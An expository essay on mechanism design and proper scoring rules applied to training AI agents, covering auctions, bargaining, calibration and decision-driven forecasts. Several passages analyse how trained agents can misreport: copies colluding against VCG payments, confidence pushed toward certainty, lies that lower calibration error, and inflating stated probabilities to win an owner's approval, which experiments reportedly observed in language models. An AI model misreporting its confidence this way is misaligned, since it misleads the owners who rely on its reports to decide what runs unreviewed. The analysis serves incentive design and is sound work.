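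Laffont and Green (1977), in *Characterization of Satisfactory Mechanisms for the Revelation of Preferences for Public Goods*, proved that if the parties' values can vary freely, every payment rule with dominant strategies and efficient outcomes belongs to this family. The van example suggests why. Moving the delivery from noon to morning costs B and C $5. If shop A paid only $4 more for the morning and preferred it by $4.50, A would exaggerate to get it, and the three shops together would lose 50 cents. If A paid $6 more and preferred the morning by $5.50, it would understate its preference. Only a difference of exactly $5 makes A's choice match the group's interest for every value A might have.

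Sun, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models*, applied these payments to a service that trains one language model for several groups of customers. Each group reports its size and a scoring function for the model's answers. The service trains the model to maximize the groups' total reported value, minus a penalty for moving too far from the original model. Without payments, a group that attaches some value even to its least favourite answer can gain by reporting a lower value for it. VCG payments, adjusted for the penalty, make honest reporting of both size and preferences a dominant strategy. If noise shifts each reported score by at most ε, a group of w members can gain at most 2wε by misreporting its preferences. But computing the payments exactly takes one additional training run for every group, since the service must know which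 model it would have trained without that group. Sun and colleagues tested the scheme with Meta's open model Llama-2 7B and two simulated groups, such as one that wanted harmless answers and one that wanted humorous ones, choosing among mixtures of already trained models. Exaggeration raised a group's value from the model, but it also raised the payment enough that honesty was the best of the reports they tried. The simulated groups did not learn how to report, so the experiment tested the payments but not how participants would behave.

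When honesty is a dominant strategy, no party gains by lying alone, but a group may still gain by lying together. Green and Laffont (1979), in *Coalition Incentive Compatibility*, showed that no choice of h_i prevents such group manipulation. Ausubel and Milgrom, in *The Lovely but Lonely Vickrey Auction*, give an example with two radio licences. One bidder would pay $2 billion for the pair and nothing for a single licence, while two others would each pay $0.5 billion for one. If everyone is honest, the first bidder gets both. But if the two small bidders each claim that one licence is worth $2 billion, they win and pay nothing, because the best reported total for the other bidders is $2 billion with or without each of them. A single bidder could do the same under two names. A developer who runs several copies of an agent could make them collude in this way, and training might do so if it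 rewards the copies jointly.

### Bargaining with money from outside

A sale between one buyer and one seller is also a joint decision with two possible outcomes. Trading is worth v to the buyer and −c to the seller, and not trading is worth zero to both. With h_i set to zero, the buyer pays the seller's reported cost and the seller receives the buyer's reported limit. In the original rice sale, the buyer pays $1 and the seller receives $2.

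The seller's report affects whether the sale happens but not the price the seller receives. If the seller's cost is $1 and an honest buyer's limit is $2, the seller receives $2 for any reported cost below $2, and a higher report loses a sale worth $1 to the seller. If the buyer's limit is 90 cents, an honest seller makes no sale, and one that understates its cost to make the sale loses 10 cents. The same reasoning applies to the buyer, so honest reporting is the dominant strategy for both, and every worthwhile sale happens.

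An outside party has to pay the difference between v and c, which is $1 in this sale. If costs and limits lie between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, half of all pairs can trade at a profit, and the average difference among those pairs is 1/3. The average subsidy is therefore 1/6, which equals the average gain from trade, so the buyer and seller together receive twice what the trade creates. According to Ausubel and Milgrom, the main point of Vickrey's article was that a government marketing agency couldn't run such a rule in a market with both buyers and sellers unless it paid suppliers more than it collected from purchasers.

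### Rules without payments

The van example shows that payments can make honesty optimal. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite each proved in the 1970s that rules without payments are much more limited. Suppose such a rule chooses among three or more outcomes, parties may rank the outcomes in any order, and every outcome wins under some combination of rankings. If honesty is dominant for every party, then one party is a dictator, whose favourite always wins.

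Suppose the three shops rank the delivery times, each time gets 2 points for a first place and 1 for a second, and the later time wins ties. Shop A ranks them morning, noon, evening. Shop B ranks them noon, evening, morning, and shop C evening, noon, morning. Noon wins with 4 points to the evening's 3. But if C claims to prefer the morning to noon, all three times get 3 points and C's favourite, the evening, wins the tie.

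Nisan's proof starts with a rule under which honesty is a dominant strategy. If a change in one party's ranking moves the outcome from x to y, that party must have moved y from below x to above it, since otherwise it could gain by lying under one of the two rankings. The proof then uses the rule to build a group ranking, which places x above y if the rule picks x when both are moved to the top of everyone's list. This ranking is consistent, it respects unanimous preferences, and its order of x and y depends only on how the parties rank those two. Kenneth Arrow had already proved that any such group ranking must copy one party's ranking, so the rule must have a dictator.

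The theorem doesn't apply if some rankings are impossible. For example, if each shop has a best time and likes other times less the further they are from it, the rule can pick the median of the reported best times. A shop that prefers a time earlier than the median can change the median only by reporting a time later than it, which makes the outcome worse for that shop. If the rule picks the mean instead, a shop can gain by misreporting. Novikov describes the same problem when a planner averages experts' estimates. An expert who wants a result higher than the average gains by inflating their estimate.

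### Payments that have to balance

The three shops pay $3 in total, which the rule gives to no one. Giving each shop a third would create a new incentive to lie. If shop C reports that noon is worth only 50 cents to it, noon still wins, but A pays $1.50 and B pays $2.50, so C's share rises from $1 to $1.33. In other cases the payments don't cover the cost. If two shops value a shared $5 freezer at $4 and $3, Clarke's payments are only $2 and $1.

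*Efficiency and Budget Balance* (2016) credits Green and Laffont with a proof, published in 1979, that a rule that makes honesty dominant generally cannot be both efficient and budget-balanced. A bargain between a buyer with value v and a seller with cost c shows why. The gain from trade, G, is v − c if this is positive and 0 otherwise. If honesty is dominant and every worthwhile sale happens, the payments must have the VCG form. The seller's payoff is then G minus an amount that depends only on v, and the buyer's is G minus an amount that depends only on c. If the budget balances, the two payoffs add up to G, so the two subtracted amounts must also add up to G. But G is not in general the sum of a function of v and a function of c, because the effect of raising v on G depends on c.

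| | Cost 0 | Cost 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Limit 1 | G = 1 | G = 0 |
| Limit 3 | G = 3 | G = 1 |

If G were such a sum, raising the limit from 1 to 3 would add the same amount in both columns. But it adds 2 in one column and 1 in the other, so no balanced payments exist.

*Efficiency and Budget Balance* also shows that some rules can balance their budget only if they have a "sink", a party whose values the rule ignores and who receives the others' payments. This holds when the rule involves no chance and each party may attach any value within a range to any outcome. In a second-price auction, the owner of the rice is the sink. The auction balances because nobody asks the owner for a minimum price, and an owner who could name one would often gain by overstating it. In a bargain over one item, the values are more restricted, since the buyer always wants the item and the seller always wants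 money for it. The fixed price of $1.50 therefore needs no sink or outside money, but it prevents some worthwhile sales.

Claude d'Aspremont and Louis-André Gérard-Varet found that payments can balance if honesty only has to be optimal on average against honest opponents. In the bargain with values from 0 to 1, their method gives a rule under which every worthwhile sale happens and the buyer pays the seller 1/4 + (v² − c²)/2, whether or not they trade. A buyer with a limit of v who reports r expects to gain vr − r²/2 − 1/12, which is highest at r = v. The seller's calculation is similar. But a buyer with a limit of 0 pays 1/12 on average and gains nothing from trading. About 41% of buyers, and as many sellers, expect to lose and would rather stay away.

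### Why bargaining loses some trades

Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983) proved in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* that no rule for one buyer and one seller makes every worthwhile sale happen if honesty is optimal on average, neither party expects to lose by taking part, and no outsider contributes money.

Suppose a rule makes honesty optimal for two sellers, one with a cost of 0.30 and one with a cost of 0.31. If the 0.30 seller copies the 0.31 seller's report, it sells just as often for the same money, and each sale costs it 0.01 less. Its average profit from honesty must therefore exceed the 0.31 seller's by at least 0.01 times the 0.31 seller's chance of a sale. The 0.31 seller can also copy the 0.30 seller's report, so the difference is at most 0.01 times the 0.30 seller's chance of a sale. So whatever the payments are, average profit must rise as cost falls, at a rate equal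 to the chance of a sale.

If every worthwhile sale happens, a seller with a cost of c sells to every buyer with a higher limit, so its chance of a sale is 1 − c. Adding up the increases in expected profit as the cost falls from 1 to c shows that this seller earns (1 − c)²/2 more than a seller with a cost of 1, who must expect at least zero to take part. On average this comes to 1/6. Buyers also need 1/6 on average, so the two sides together need 1/3, but trade creates only 1/6. An outsider has to supply the missing 1/6, which is the same subsidy the VCG payments require. Requiring honesty to be optimal only on average, rather than for every report the other side might make, therefore doesn't reduce the subsidy.

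The theorem requires the cost and the limit to be independent of each other and their possible ranges to overlap, with some chance of every value in each range. It also requires the parties to care only about their average profit. Myerson and Satterthwaite illustrate the condition on the ranges with a seller whose cost is either 1 or 4 and a buyer whose limit is either 0 or 3. A fixed price of 2 then produces every worthwhile sale, but if there is any chance, however small, of the values in between, efficiency becomes impossible. The condition on profit may matter more in practice. Garratt and Pycia, in *Efficient Bilateral Trade*, find that two parties can trade efficiently if they are sufficiently averse to risk or if their wealth has a large enough effect on what they will pay, and that realistic degrees of risk aversion can be enough. An agent trained on average profit has no such aversion,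 so the original theorem may fit it better than it fits people.

Myerson and Satterthwaite also found the voluntary, balanced rule with the highest average gain from trade when values range from 0 to 1. Like the sealed-offer equilibrium of Chatterjee and Samuelson, it trades only when v exceeds c by at least 1/4. Its average gain is 9/64, compared with 1/6 if every beneficial trade took place.

| Rule | Average gain from trade | Honesty | What it needs |
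| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VCG payments | 1/6 ≈ 0.167 | dominant | a subsidy of 1/6 |
| Balanced payments, no right to refuse | 1/6 ≈ 0.167 | best against honest opponents | parties who can't stay away |
| Best voluntary, balanced rule | 9/64 ≈ 0.141 | best against honest opponents | knowledge of how likely each value is |
| Fixed price of 1/2 | 1/8 = 0.125 | dominant | a suitable price |

The loss of about 16% under the best voluntary rule is specific to this case, and it can be larger with other distributions. Babaioff, Feng and Manaker Morag (2025), in *On the Efficiency of Fair and Truthful Trade Mechanisms*, cite proofs that the best rule always secures at least 1/3.15 of the full gain, or about 32%. McAfee (2007), in *The Gains from Trade Under Fixed Price Mechanisms*, showed that a fixed price loses at most half of the full gain if the seller's median cost is below the buyer's median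 limit. Competition also weakens the incentive to misreport, and Novikov cites a proof by Roberts and Postlewaite that a participant's gain from manipulating a market shrinks towards zero as the number of participants grows.

### Whether the limits bind a trainer

A trainer can avoid all three theorems. Gibbard and Satterthwaite assumed that there are no payments, but a trainer can pay in reward points. Green and Laffont required payments to balance, but reward points don't have to come from anyone. Myerson and Satterthwaite also assumed that the parties can refuse to take part, which a model in training can't do. In a simulated bargain, when the agents trade, the trainer can reward the seller with the buyer's reported limit minus the seller's true cost, and the buyer with its own true limit minus the seller's reported cost. This sets h_i to zero, which was too expensive with money, but a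 trainer can create as many points as the rule requires.

This reward also doesn't favour lying when the algorithm uses only the ranking of attempts. With other rewards, ranking can favour a lie that earns less on average. Because honesty is a dominant strategy here, an honest report never earns less than a lie against the same opposing report, so it can't rank below the lie. If different attempts meet different opposing reports, chance affects the ranking, but the honest report's average rank is still at least as high. This holds as long as the opponent can't adjust its report to the agent's, as in a sealed exchange. A rule that makes honesty optimal only on average doesn't guarantee this.

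But a trainer can bring the limits back by accident. If each agent's reward is its owner's profit, the two rewards always add up to v − c, as they would with real money. With such rewards, two agents that each maximize their own score will miss some worthwhile sales unless the trainer forces them to accept expected losses. The trainer has no financial reason to make the rewards add up this way, but might do so because the eventual owner wants profit.

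Extra points from the trainer also make collusion worse. Once the seller's reported cost is low enough for a trade, the buyer agent loses nothing by overstating its limit, and each point it adds to the limit raises the seller's reward by one point. The seller can do the same for the buyer by understating its cost. If one network plays both sides and the algorithm credits it with both rewards, it can raise its total without limit by reporting extreme values. Profit rewards prevent this because the two agents' combined reward can never exceed the real gain from the trade. A trainer who drops budget balance therefore has to cap the reports and keep the two agents' rewards separate.

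A trainer that invented the seller's cost can penalize a false report, so VCG payments are useful mainly for private values the trainer can't look up, such as the agent's own preferences among several tasks. The proof assumes that each reward point is worth the same amount to the agent, added to the value it places on a task. If the agent doesn't value points, or values each additional point less, the proof no longer applies.

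### Agents that trade with their owners' money

When an agent trades for an owner, the money is real and the owner can withdraw it, so the theorems apply again. A marketplace for such agents could pay the subsidy itself, but in the example it would spend about 0.167 per pair of agents to raise the average gain from trade by 0.026. Even the second-price auction, which needs no subsidy, may not protect an owner with limited funds. *Efficient Constrained Combinatorial Auctions* finds that the guarantees for VCG payments fail if even one party can't pay as much as it is willing to. If the rice is worth $2 to a buyer with only $1.50, and the next-highest bid is $1.70, a buyer who bids honestly wins but can't afford the price.

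It is harder to decide what the owner's agent should do when the rules don't make honest reports optimal. In the earlier sealed-offer example, the price is halfway between the offers and values range from 0 to 1. The table gives each owner's average profit, followed by two rules under which honesty is a dominant strategy.

| Arrangement | Seller's owner | Buyer's owner |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sealed offers, both agents offer their true limits | 0.083 | 0.083 |
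| Sealed offers, honest seller, buyer shades as profitably as possible | 0.037 | 0.111 |
| Sealed offers, both shade as in the equilibrium | 0.070 | 0.070 |
| Fixed price of 1/2, both honest | 0.063 | 0.063 |
| Profit-maximizing broker, both honest | 0.021 | 0.021 |

Both owners earn more if both agents are honest than if both shade their offers. But if one owner switches to an agent that shades, that owner's profit rises from 0.083 to 0.111 and the other's falls to 0.037. An owner who expects the other side to shade would therefore not choose an agent that offers its true limit. In a less formal negotiation, disclosure can be even worse for the seller, because a buyer that learns the seller's cost and sets the price can offer barely more than that cost, both now and in later sales.

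Training under subsidized points doesn't remove the difficulty. An agent that has learned to work out its best report under the current rules will be honest under VCG payments but will shade its offer in the sealed-offer bargain. If it has instead learned simply to state its true cost, it will do so in the bargain too, which costs its owner money. The subsidized reward also gives the seller no reason to negotiate a higher price, since it already receives the buyer's whole limit. An owner who wants an agent that bargains hard would therefore have reason to train it again.

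Owners also have reasons to accept an honest agent. A marketplace can adopt rules that make honesty the owner's best choice, and in the table each owner earns only about a tenth less with a fixed price than by shading. An owner who can't tell how the other side will shade may prefer the fixed price to the risk of getting 0.037. Owners could also agree to use honest agents and share the larger gain, if they could verify one another's agents. Honesty also doesn't require disclosure. An asking price is not a claim about cost, so training an agent never to make false claims may cost its owner much less than training it to reveal its limit.

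However, the marketplace has its own interests. The broker in the last row maximizes its own profit, and Myerson and Satterthwaite show that it does this by arranging a trade only if v exceeds c by at least 1/2. With a limit of 0.9 and a cost of 0.3, it charges the buyer 0.8, pays the seller 0.4 and keeps the difference. Neither side can gain by lying to the broker, but both owners would earn more if their agents bargained directly, even though the agents would then shade their offers. Ausubel and Milgrom report that practical uses of Vickrey's design are "rare at best", partly because it can bring in so little revenue, though online auctions with automatic bidding come close to it for single items. Until marketplaces choose rules that protect honest reports, an owner who lets an agent reveal its limit has to trust whoever receives it.

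## Proofs: scoring a report against what happens, and what persuasion does to the score

Auction and bargaining rules can use only the parties' own reports, because nobody ever observes what the rice was really worth to a bidder. An agent's confidence is easier to reward, because later events bear on it. If an agent gives a delivery a 70% chance of arriving by Friday, nobody can see whether it believes that figure, but on Friday we can see whether the delivery has arrived. A *proper scoring rule* is a payment that depends on the stated probability and the outcome, and its expected value is highest when the agent states the probability it believes. The rule is *strictly proper* if any other statement gives a lower expected payment.

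### The Brier score

An agent answers a question and states a probability r that its answer is right. A checker then marks the answer 1 if right and 0 if wrong. The Brier score penalizes the agent by the squared difference between r and the mark. The table shows the losses for an agent that believes its answer has a 70% chance of being right.

| Stated probability | Loss if right | Loss if wrong | Average loss |
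| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.7 | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.30 |

For any belief p and report r, the average loss is p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r². Multiplying out gives r² − 2pr + p, which equals (r − p)² + p(1 − p). The agent can't change p(1 − p), because it doesn't depend on r. The term (r − p)² is zero when r = p and positive otherwise, so only the honest report minimizes the average loss. Misreporting by 0.2 in either direction adds 0.04 to the average loss, whatever the agent believes.

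A scoring rule must be strictly proper to make honesty better than every lie. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of a flat $5 for any forecast, which is proper because a lie gains nothing, but gives no reason to be honest. Penalizing the gap between the report and the mark without squaring it isn't even proper. An agent that believes an event is 70% likely would lose 0.42 on average by reporting 0.7, but only 0.30 by reporting 1.

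An algorithm that uses only the ranking of attempts can reverse this incentive, as in the earlier example of a lie that usually outranks honesty. If 16 attempts give the same answer and differ only in the stated probability, an attempt that states 1 ranks first whenever the answer is right. If the answer is right seven times in ten, the algorithm would push the stated probability towards 1. Forecasting contests have the same flaw. *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (Lovén, Do and colleagues, 2026) cites work showing that a winner-take-all prize leads forecasters to exaggerate.

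### The curve behind every proper score

Let G(p) be the average score of an honest agent with belief p. For the Brier score, G(p) = −p(1 − p), a curve that is zero at both ends and lowest, at −0.25, in the middle. The average score of an agent that always says 0.9 is a straight line in p, running from −0.81 if its answers are never right to −0.01 if they always are. The line touches the curve at p = 0.9 and lies below it everywhere else. At p = 0.7 the line is at −0.25 and the curve is at −0.21, as in the table.

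Leonard Savage in 1971, and Tilmann Gneiting and Adrian Raftery in 2007, showed that every proper score can be built from a convex curve G, meaning one that bends upwards like a bowl. An agent that reports r gets the score G(r) + G′(r)(x − r), where x is the mark and G′(r) is the slope of the curve at r. For a fixed report r, the agent's average score, plotted against its belief p, is a straight line that touches the curve at r. A convex curve never falls below such a line, so an agent with belief p can't average more than G(p), which is the average score for reporting honestly. Conversely, under any proper score, each report gives a straight line, and the honest score at each p equals the highest of these lines. The upper edge of a set of straight lines is always convex, so the honest score is a convex curve.

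With G(p) = p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p), the formula gives the log score, which is the logarithm of the probability the agent gave to what happened. An agent that believes the probability is 70% scores −0.61 on average if it reports 70% and −0.76 if it reports 90%. If it reports 100% and is wrong, its loss is infinite, and Chen and colleagues leave the log score out of their definitions for that reason. A trainer who uses the log score has to cap the reports, and a cap at 99% limits the loss to about 4.6.

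The earlier comparison of sellers with costs of 0.30 and 0.31 uses the same geometry. A seller's average profit from a fixed report is a straight line in its cost, so its average profit from honest reporting is a convex curve, and the steepness of that curve is its chance of a sale. *General Truthfulness Characterizations Via Convex Analysis* (2012) derives results for both scoring rules and mechanisms from one theorem about convex functions.

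### Grading answers as right or wrong

Many tests of question answering give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one or for "I don't know". An agent whose best guess has a 10% chance of being right scores 0.1 on average by guessing and 0 by abstaining, and any guess that could be right scores better on average than abstaining. If a wrong answer loses 3 points, an answer the agent believes is right with probability p scores p − 3(1 − p) = 4p − 3 on average, which is positive only when p is above 75%. With a penalty of k points, answering scores better than abstaining only when p is above k/(k + 1), which is 90% for a penalty of 9.

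Such a test becomes a proper score if the agent states a probability and the grader submits its answer only when that probability is above 75%. The agent then does at least as well by stating its real belief as by stating anything else. *Underspecified Human Decision Experiments Considered Harmful* (2024) gives the general construction, in which the scorer takes the action that would be best if the reported belief were true. This turns any score into an equivalent proper one, much as the revelation principle turns any rules into rules under which honest reporting is optimal. The new score isn't strictly proper, though, because an agent that believes 80% does equally well by saying 80% or 99%. The grader therefore learns only which side of 75% the belief is on.

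*Proper Calibeating* (2026) restates the converse, which goes back to Savage, that every proper score is the payoff from some decision. For the Brier score, the decision is whether to submit an answer when the penalty is random. After the agent states its probability of being right, the grader draws a threshold t uniformly between 0 and 1 and submits the answer if the stated probability is above t. A right answer then gains 1 − t and a wrong one loses t. An agent that overstates its belief risks submissions that lose points on average, and one that understates it risks missing submissions that would gain points on average. Averaged over all thresholds, the payoff is half the Brier score plus an amount that doesn't depend on the report.

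### Why calibration error rewards some lies

Developers often judge stated probabilities by their *calibration*. An agent is calibrated if, for example, 70% of the answers to which it gives a 70% chance are right. The usual measure, expected calibration error, groups answers by stated probability, compares that probability with the share of right answers in the group, and averages the gaps. Rewarding an agent for keeping this error low can encourage it to lie. Suppose an agent answers two questions and believes its first answer has a 90% chance of being right and its second a 10% chance.

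| Right answers | Chance | Error if honest | Error if it says 0.5 twice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Only the first | 81% | 0.1 | 0 |
| Both | 9% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Neither | 9% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Only the second | 1% | 0.9 | 0 |
| Average | | 0.18 | 0.09 |

Saying 0.5 twice halves the error but gives the listener no information about which answer to trust. Honest reporting does better here under the Brier score, with an average loss of 0.09 per question against 0.25 for saying 0.5.

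*A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (Hartline, Hu and Wu, 2025) shows that the flaw is general. Under the earlier measures, an agent never does worse by replacing all its reports with their average, however the answers turn out. In one example, the true probabilities are spread between 1/3 and 2/3. An honest agent's reports are then all different, so each group contains one answer and the error is at least 1/3 however many questions there are. If an agent always reports 0.5, its error shrinks towards zero as the number of questions grows.

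Their replacement picks a random dividing point between 0 and 1 and splits the reports into those below and above it. It adds up the differences between report and mark within each group, squares the two totals, and averages over all dividing points. Each squared total splits like the Brier loss, into a term that is zero for honest reports and a variance that the reports can't affect. In the two-question example, honesty and saying 0.5 twice now have the same average error. If the questions are a random sample, honesty is the only best policy.

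An agent that makes a series of forecasts can also lie to improve its record. Suppose a forecaster has said 50% on ten days and it rained on four, one fewer than the forecasts implied. The forecaster now knows that it will rain tomorrow. If it says 100%, the record will still be off by one day. If it says 50%, there will be five rainy days against an implied 5.5, so the record will be off by only half a day. Qiao and Zhao (2025), in *Truthfulness of Decision-Theoretic Calibration Measures*, prove that this kind of problem is partly unavoidable, because no measure can give a low error to someone who forecasts fair coins correctly, limit the losses of everyone who acts on the forecasts, and also prevent large gains from misreporting. The conflict largely disappears if small random shifts affect the true probabilities, and for that case they construct a measure that is close to truthful.

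A trainer can avoid these difficulties by applying the Brier score to each answer, but the score doesn't measure calibration. A forecaster who correctly gives every fair coin a 50% chance loses 0.25 each time, so a high loss may mean only that the questions were hard.

### When the report also persuades

In all these cases the agent gains nothing from what a listener does with its report. Now suppose that a rice seller's agent states the probability that a delivery will arrive by Friday, and that the buyer orders more the higher the figure is. The agent's reward is w_A times the stated probability plus w_C times the Brier score. On average it earns

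w_A r − w_C[(r − p)² + p(1 − p)].

Raising r by a tiny amount δ adds w_A δ to the expected reward and subtracts 2w_C(r − p)δ. These amounts are equal when r = p + w_A/(2w_C), so the best report overstates p by w_A/(2w_C).

With w_C = 1 and w_A = 0.2, the excess is 0.1. An agent that believes 0.7 has an expected score of 0.14 − 0.21 = −0.07 if it reports 0.7, 0.16 − 0.22 = −0.06 if it reports 0.8, and −0.07 again if it reports 0.9. Raising w_C to 10 reduces the excess to 0.01, but no finite w_C removes it. Overstating the belief by e adds w_A e to the score and subtracts w_C e², which is smaller than w_A e when e is small enough.

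Multiplying the score until it outweighs any private gain, as Bergemann and colleagues suggest, therefore works only if the smallest possible lie lowers the expected score by a fixed amount. This is true for an agent that may state only multiples of 0.1. If it believes exactly 0.7, saying 0.8 gains 0.1w_A and loses 0.01w_C, so honesty is optimal once w_C is at least ten times w_A. But if its belief is just below the midpoint between two permitted figures, it still rounds up, even though the lower figure is closer.

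Under the Brier score, the excess is the same for every belief as long as the report stays below 1. A buyer who knows both weights can subtract 0.1 and recover the belief. Lovén and Tarkoma (2026) point out in *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration* that publishing the excess would restore calibration for every reader. In the example, this correction fails for beliefs above 0.9, which all become reports of 1. Under the log score, the excess also depends on the belief. With the same weights, an agent that believes 0.7 reports about 0.739 and one that believes 0.95 reports about 0.958, so the buyer needs a different correction for each report.

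Few listeners respond linearly to a report. If a report of r brings approval with probability q(r), and approval is worth w_A, the excess is w_A/(2w_C) times the slope of q at r. Lovén and colleagues prove this for smooth q and small w_A/w_C. The excess is therefore largest where q is steepest.

### Forecasts that choose the action

The seller's agent's report doesn't affect whether the van arrives. Often, though, a report determines which action someone takes, and nobody sees how the rejected options would have turned out. Suppose an agent believes that fix A for a faulty program has a 60% chance of working and fix B has a 10% chance. The owner tries whichever fix has the higher forecast and gives the agent a Brier score for that forecast. If the agent is honest, the owner tries A, and the agent's expected loss is 0.24. If it claims that A has no chance but reports B honestly, the owner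 tries B, and the expected loss is only 0.09. Lying lowers the loss because B's 90% chance of failure makes its outcome easier to predict than A's.

Paying the agent only for improving on an earlier forecast doesn't remove the problem. In an example from Chen and colleagues, a company will invest in solar or wind energy, whichever seems more likely to make a profit. The latest forecast gives solar a 2/3 chance and wind 2/5. An expert agrees about wind but thinks solar has only a 1/3 chance. If the expert reports this, the company chooses wind, and the expert earns nothing because the wind forecast hasn't changed. If the expert also claims that wind has no chance, the company chooses solar, the worse investment, and the expert earns 2/9 on average for correcting the solar forecast.

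Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm proved in 2010 that if the decision-maker always takes the option with the best forecast, no scoring rule that treats the options alike can give the expert a strict reason to be honest. Chen and colleagues showed that strict honesty requires every option to have some chance of being chosen, whatever the forecasts. Suppose the owner tries the better-looking fix 95% of the time and the other 5%, and divides the score by the probability of choosing the fix it tried. The division cancels the effect of the agent's influence over which fix gets scored, so the agent's average loss is the sum of its Brier losses on the two fixes, and it does best to be honest about both. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) adds that the forecasters needn't know the decision rule as long as they trust that every option has a chance.

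This method lowers the owner's success rate from 60% to 57.5%, because the owner sometimes knowingly tries the worse fix. If it tried the worse fix only 1% of the time, its success rate would be 59.5%, but it would multiply the score on that fix by 100, and a single result could outweigh hundreds of others in training.

The owner can avoid randomizing if it needs only a recommendation. Chen and colleagues show that paying the expert in line with the decision-maker's gain makes it optimal for the expert to recommend the best option. *Beyond Self-Resolution* (2026) applies the same payment to advice given in ordinary language. The owner can also get an honest probability for the recommended option. One way is to add a point for success to the Brier score, which raises an honest agent's average score from −p(1 − p) to p². This increases with p, so the agent averages 0.36 by recommending A and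 0.01 by recommending B. But its opinion of the rejected fix no longer affects its score. According to Lovén and colleagues, Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer proved in 2020 that this limit is general, and that only the expected value of the recommended action can be honestly elicited when reports drive the decision.

Two other designs change how the owner scores forecasts. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) scores forecasts of something that can be observed whichever option the decision-maker takes. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) has two or more forecasters compete in a zero-sum game, and the decision-maker uses the most favourable forecast for each option. An agent that wrongly disparages A gains nothing if its rival says 60%, because the owner tries A anyway and scores both agents on the result. This protection depends on the rival knowing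 enough and not colluding. A trainer with a simulator can more simply run both fixes and score both forecasts.

### Approval and the trilemma

Even if the trainer checks every result, an agent may want the decision itself to go a certain way. Suppose an agent proposes changes to a shop's ordering program and states the probability that each will work. The owner either runs a change at once or has an employee review it. Compared with a review, running a change that works saves $3 and running one that fails costs $7. If p is the probability that the change works, running it at once pays when 3p − 7(1 − p) is positive, or when p is above 0.7. The agent gets the Brier score with w_C = 1, and approval is worth 0.04 to it. Even if the trainer didn't plan it, this second incentive arises whenever an agent earns rewards for completed tasks and can complete a task only with approval.

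If the owner approves every report of at least 0.7, an agent that believes 0.5 loses 0.04 in expected score by claiming 0.7, which is exactly what approval is worth to the agent. Every change with a belief above 0.5 is therefore approved. If beliefs between 0 and 1 are equally likely, the owner gains an average of 25 cents per change, compared with 45 cents from correct decisions.

Lovén and colleagues call the underlying conflict a trilemma between helpfulness, calibration and autonomy. A helpful agent always proposes the most useful action, a calibrated agent always states its belief, and an autonomous agent always gets approval. Suppose an agent has 100 tasks. In 60 of them, the best change has a 90% chance of working. In the other 40, the best change has a 60% chance, and the agent could instead propose a smaller, safer one.

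| Policy | Proposes the best change | States its belief | Gets approval at a bar of 0.7 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ask permission | 100 tasks | 100 tasks | 60 tasks |
| Inflate | 100 tasks | 60 tasks | 100 tasks |
| Play safe | 60 tasks | 100 tasks | 100 tasks |

No policy reaches 100 in every column, because in the 40 harder tasks an agent that proposes the best change and states its belief reports 0.6, and the owner refuses. This result is modest on its own, since an owner who sets a bar doesn't want all 100 approvals. The conflict matters because the agent's reward favors overstating its belief. In each of those 40 tasks, the agent loses 0.01 and gains 0.04 by claiming 0.7.

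The theorem holds only if calibration means that each report matches the agent's belief about that particular task. An agent that reports 0.78 for all 100 tasks is right 78% of the time, so it passes the usual calibration tests and always meets the threshold.

The owner could look for an approval rule that doesn't tempt the agent. Suppose the probability of approval equals the stated probability. The rule's slope is then 1 everywhere, so the agent overstates every belief by 0.02, and the owner can subtract that amount. But a change with a 30% chance of working now gets approved 32% of the time. On average the owner loses about 21 cents per change, which is worse than reviewing everything. Lovén and Tarkoma prove that if any rule can sort the changes perfectly, no straight-line rule is optimal. A straight line raises the chance of approval gradually, but the owner wants a sharp division between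 good and bad changes. Any rule that separates them sharply also lets some agents gain by misreporting, so the owner's best rule encourages overstatement even if the agent's reward contains no mistake.

### Setting the bar where only good changes reach it

The owner can allow for the inflation by raising the bar for approval. An agent that believes 0.7 will accept a loss of up to 0.04 in Brier score to get approval, and it loses exactly that much by overstating its belief by 0.2. Lovén and Tarkoma call the resulting report, 0.9, the *reserve*. In general, the reserve is the break-even belief plus √(w_A/w_C), where w_A is again the value of approval. With the bar at 0.9, agents behave as follows.

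| Belief | Cost of claiming 0.9 | Report | Decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.65 | 0.0625 | 0.65 | review |
| 0.75 | 0.0225 | 0.90 | run |
| 0.85 | 0.0025 | 0.90 | run |
| 0.95 | none needed | 0.95 | run |

Every change with a belief above 0.7 runs and no other does, so the decisions are right. But the reports aren't honest, because every belief between 0.7 and 0.9 is reported as 0.9. No correction can recover the original beliefs from those reports.

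This does no harm to an owner who uses the number only to decide between running and reviewing. Lovén and Tarkoma contrast this owner with a doctor who acts on a triage score, an insurer who sets a premium from a stated risk, and someone who averages many forecasts. These readers would take 0.9 at face value, although the beliefs that lead to that report average 0.8 if all are equally likely.

The reserve doesn't depend on how common each belief is, unlike the direct mechanism for sealed offers, which needed the probabilities of all costs and limits. It does depend on the scoring rule, and under the log score with the same weights, the bar would be about 0.82. The reserve works only if the agent inflates. The table gives the owner's average gain per change for two kinds of agent.

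| Bar | Agent that maximizes its reward | Agent that states its belief |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.7 | 25 cents | 45 cents |
| 0.9 | 45 cents | 25 cents |

Training could produce an agent that reports honestly or one that inflates its reports. An agent that believes 0.72 loses slightly by reporting 0.8, and gains 0.0076 only if it goes all the way to 0.9. A learning algorithm that tried only small adjustments to the agent's reports would therefore keep it honest, and the owner would refuse most of the agent's good changes. Lovén and colleagues prove that if an agent's reports vary enough around its belief, standard training pushes them upwards. In their experiments, language models inflated their reports as predicted.

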